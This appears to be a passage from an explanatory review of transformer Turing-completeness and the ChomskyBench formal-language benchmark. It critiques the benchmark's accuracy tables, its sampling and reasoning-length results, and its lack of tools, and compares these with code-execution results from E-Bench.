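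Cui and colleagues object to calling such transformers Turing-complete, because a longer input requires a longer window and they regard a transformer with a longer window as a different model. On their view, Li and Wang's theorem describes how much memory a family of models needs, and a single deployed model becomes Turing-complete only through the software around it.

### ChomskyBench

All these proofs assume that the model never makes a mistake, but language models do. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time.

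In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues tested 12 models on ChomskyBench, their benchmark of 115 tasks from all four levels of the hierarchy. One task lists the rules of a linear bounded automaton that recognises palindromes. The model has to simulate the automaton on the string abba and report the number of steps, the final state and the number of each of two kinds of mark.

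An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 27.8% accuracy, although it got an average of 56.3% of the parts right. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models. The context-free tasks have two columns because some of them need a nondeterministic stack machine.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
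|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.333 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.417 | 0.207 | 0.190 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.333 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.214 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.058 | 0.183 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance is "strictly stratified by the Chomsky Hierarchy", but their results do not support "strictly". Of the 12 models, only Qwen3-235B gets worse at every step up the hierarchy. GPT-5 did about three times as well on recursively enumerable tasks as on deterministic context-free ones. If the two context-free classes are merged, three models follow the order.

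A looser trend does hold, with 11 of the 12 models scoring higher on regular tasks than on recursively enumerable ones. But each class has fewer than 30 tasks, so a single answer changes a score by three to five percentage points. GPT-5's score of 0.069 is two correct answers out of 29. The scores by class also fit a total of 125 tasks instead of 115, so the averages are probably slightly too high.

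There is also little reason to expect the difficulty of tasks to strictly follow the order of the hierarchy. Turing machines belong to its top level, but simulating a given one for 20 steps is a finite task and can be easier than simulating a finite automaton on a string of 200 symbols. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as inputs got longer, as one would expect if errors accumulate over the steps.

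Dong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors by having DeepSeek V3.1 grade wrong answers from seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. Five of the models averaged above 4 for their use of terms such as "state" and "transition", but none averaged 4 or more for applying the rules. The researchers infer that the models can interpret the description of a machine but fail to carry it out. The evidence is limited because DeepSeek V3.1 was itself one of the seven models.

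Some questions may also be unclear. In the palindrome example, the rules give two different moves for the same state and symbol, one for scanning to the end of the string and one for marking the last letter, and only the comments beside the rules indicate which applies. A wrong step count on such a question could come from the wording.

### More samples and longer reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether more computation would help DeepSeek V3.1. They had it answer each task up to 32 times and counted the task as solved if any answer was right. Accuracy rose from 0.125 with one answer to 0.178 with two, 0.233 with four and 0.391 with 32, or about 0.05 for each doubling. They saw no hard ceiling but estimated that accuracy above 0.9 would take more than 10,000 answers per task.

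The lack of a ceiling is weak evidence of ability, because this score cannot fall as the number of answers grows. A program that guessed at random would also get every task right eventually. Achieving this score in practice would require a separate checker to pick out the right answer. When Dong and colleagues instead took the most common of 32 answers, which needs no checker, accuracy was only 0.174.

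Longer reasoning helped even less. DeepSeek's thinking mode, which writes a longer chain of thought, raised average accuracy from 0.125 to 0.139, a gain of fewer than two tasks. Accuracy rose from 0.058 to 0.208 on regular tasks but fell in the other four classes. The steady improvement that Dong and colleagues describe therefore comes from sampling, and they did not measure a similar trend for reasoning length.

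The 12 models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the strongest, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Comparable tests are scarce. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (November 2026) cites TMBench as the only earlier benchmark of this kind that its authors could find, but notes that it does not use actual Turing machines. ChomskyBench, which does include Turing machine tasks, would be another.

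ChomskyBench's published set-up also gives the models no tools. Ordinary programs solved its tasks perfectly in under a millisecond, while the models took between about 10 seconds and six minutes on average, depending on the model and the class. A model that can run code only has to write a correct simulator once, rather than carry out the steps itself, and the simulator's length does not grow with the input. Cui and colleagues note that adding a tool that runs Python makes the whole system Turing-complete, whatever transformer it contains.

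*E-Bench* (2026) compares newer models, including Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with and without code execution. Its tasks are everyday product scenarios that require many tool calls, not problems about formal languages. On tasks where a model always used code when it could, code execution sharply reduced the number of separate tool calls and often raised the score, because one block of code replaced a long series of calls.
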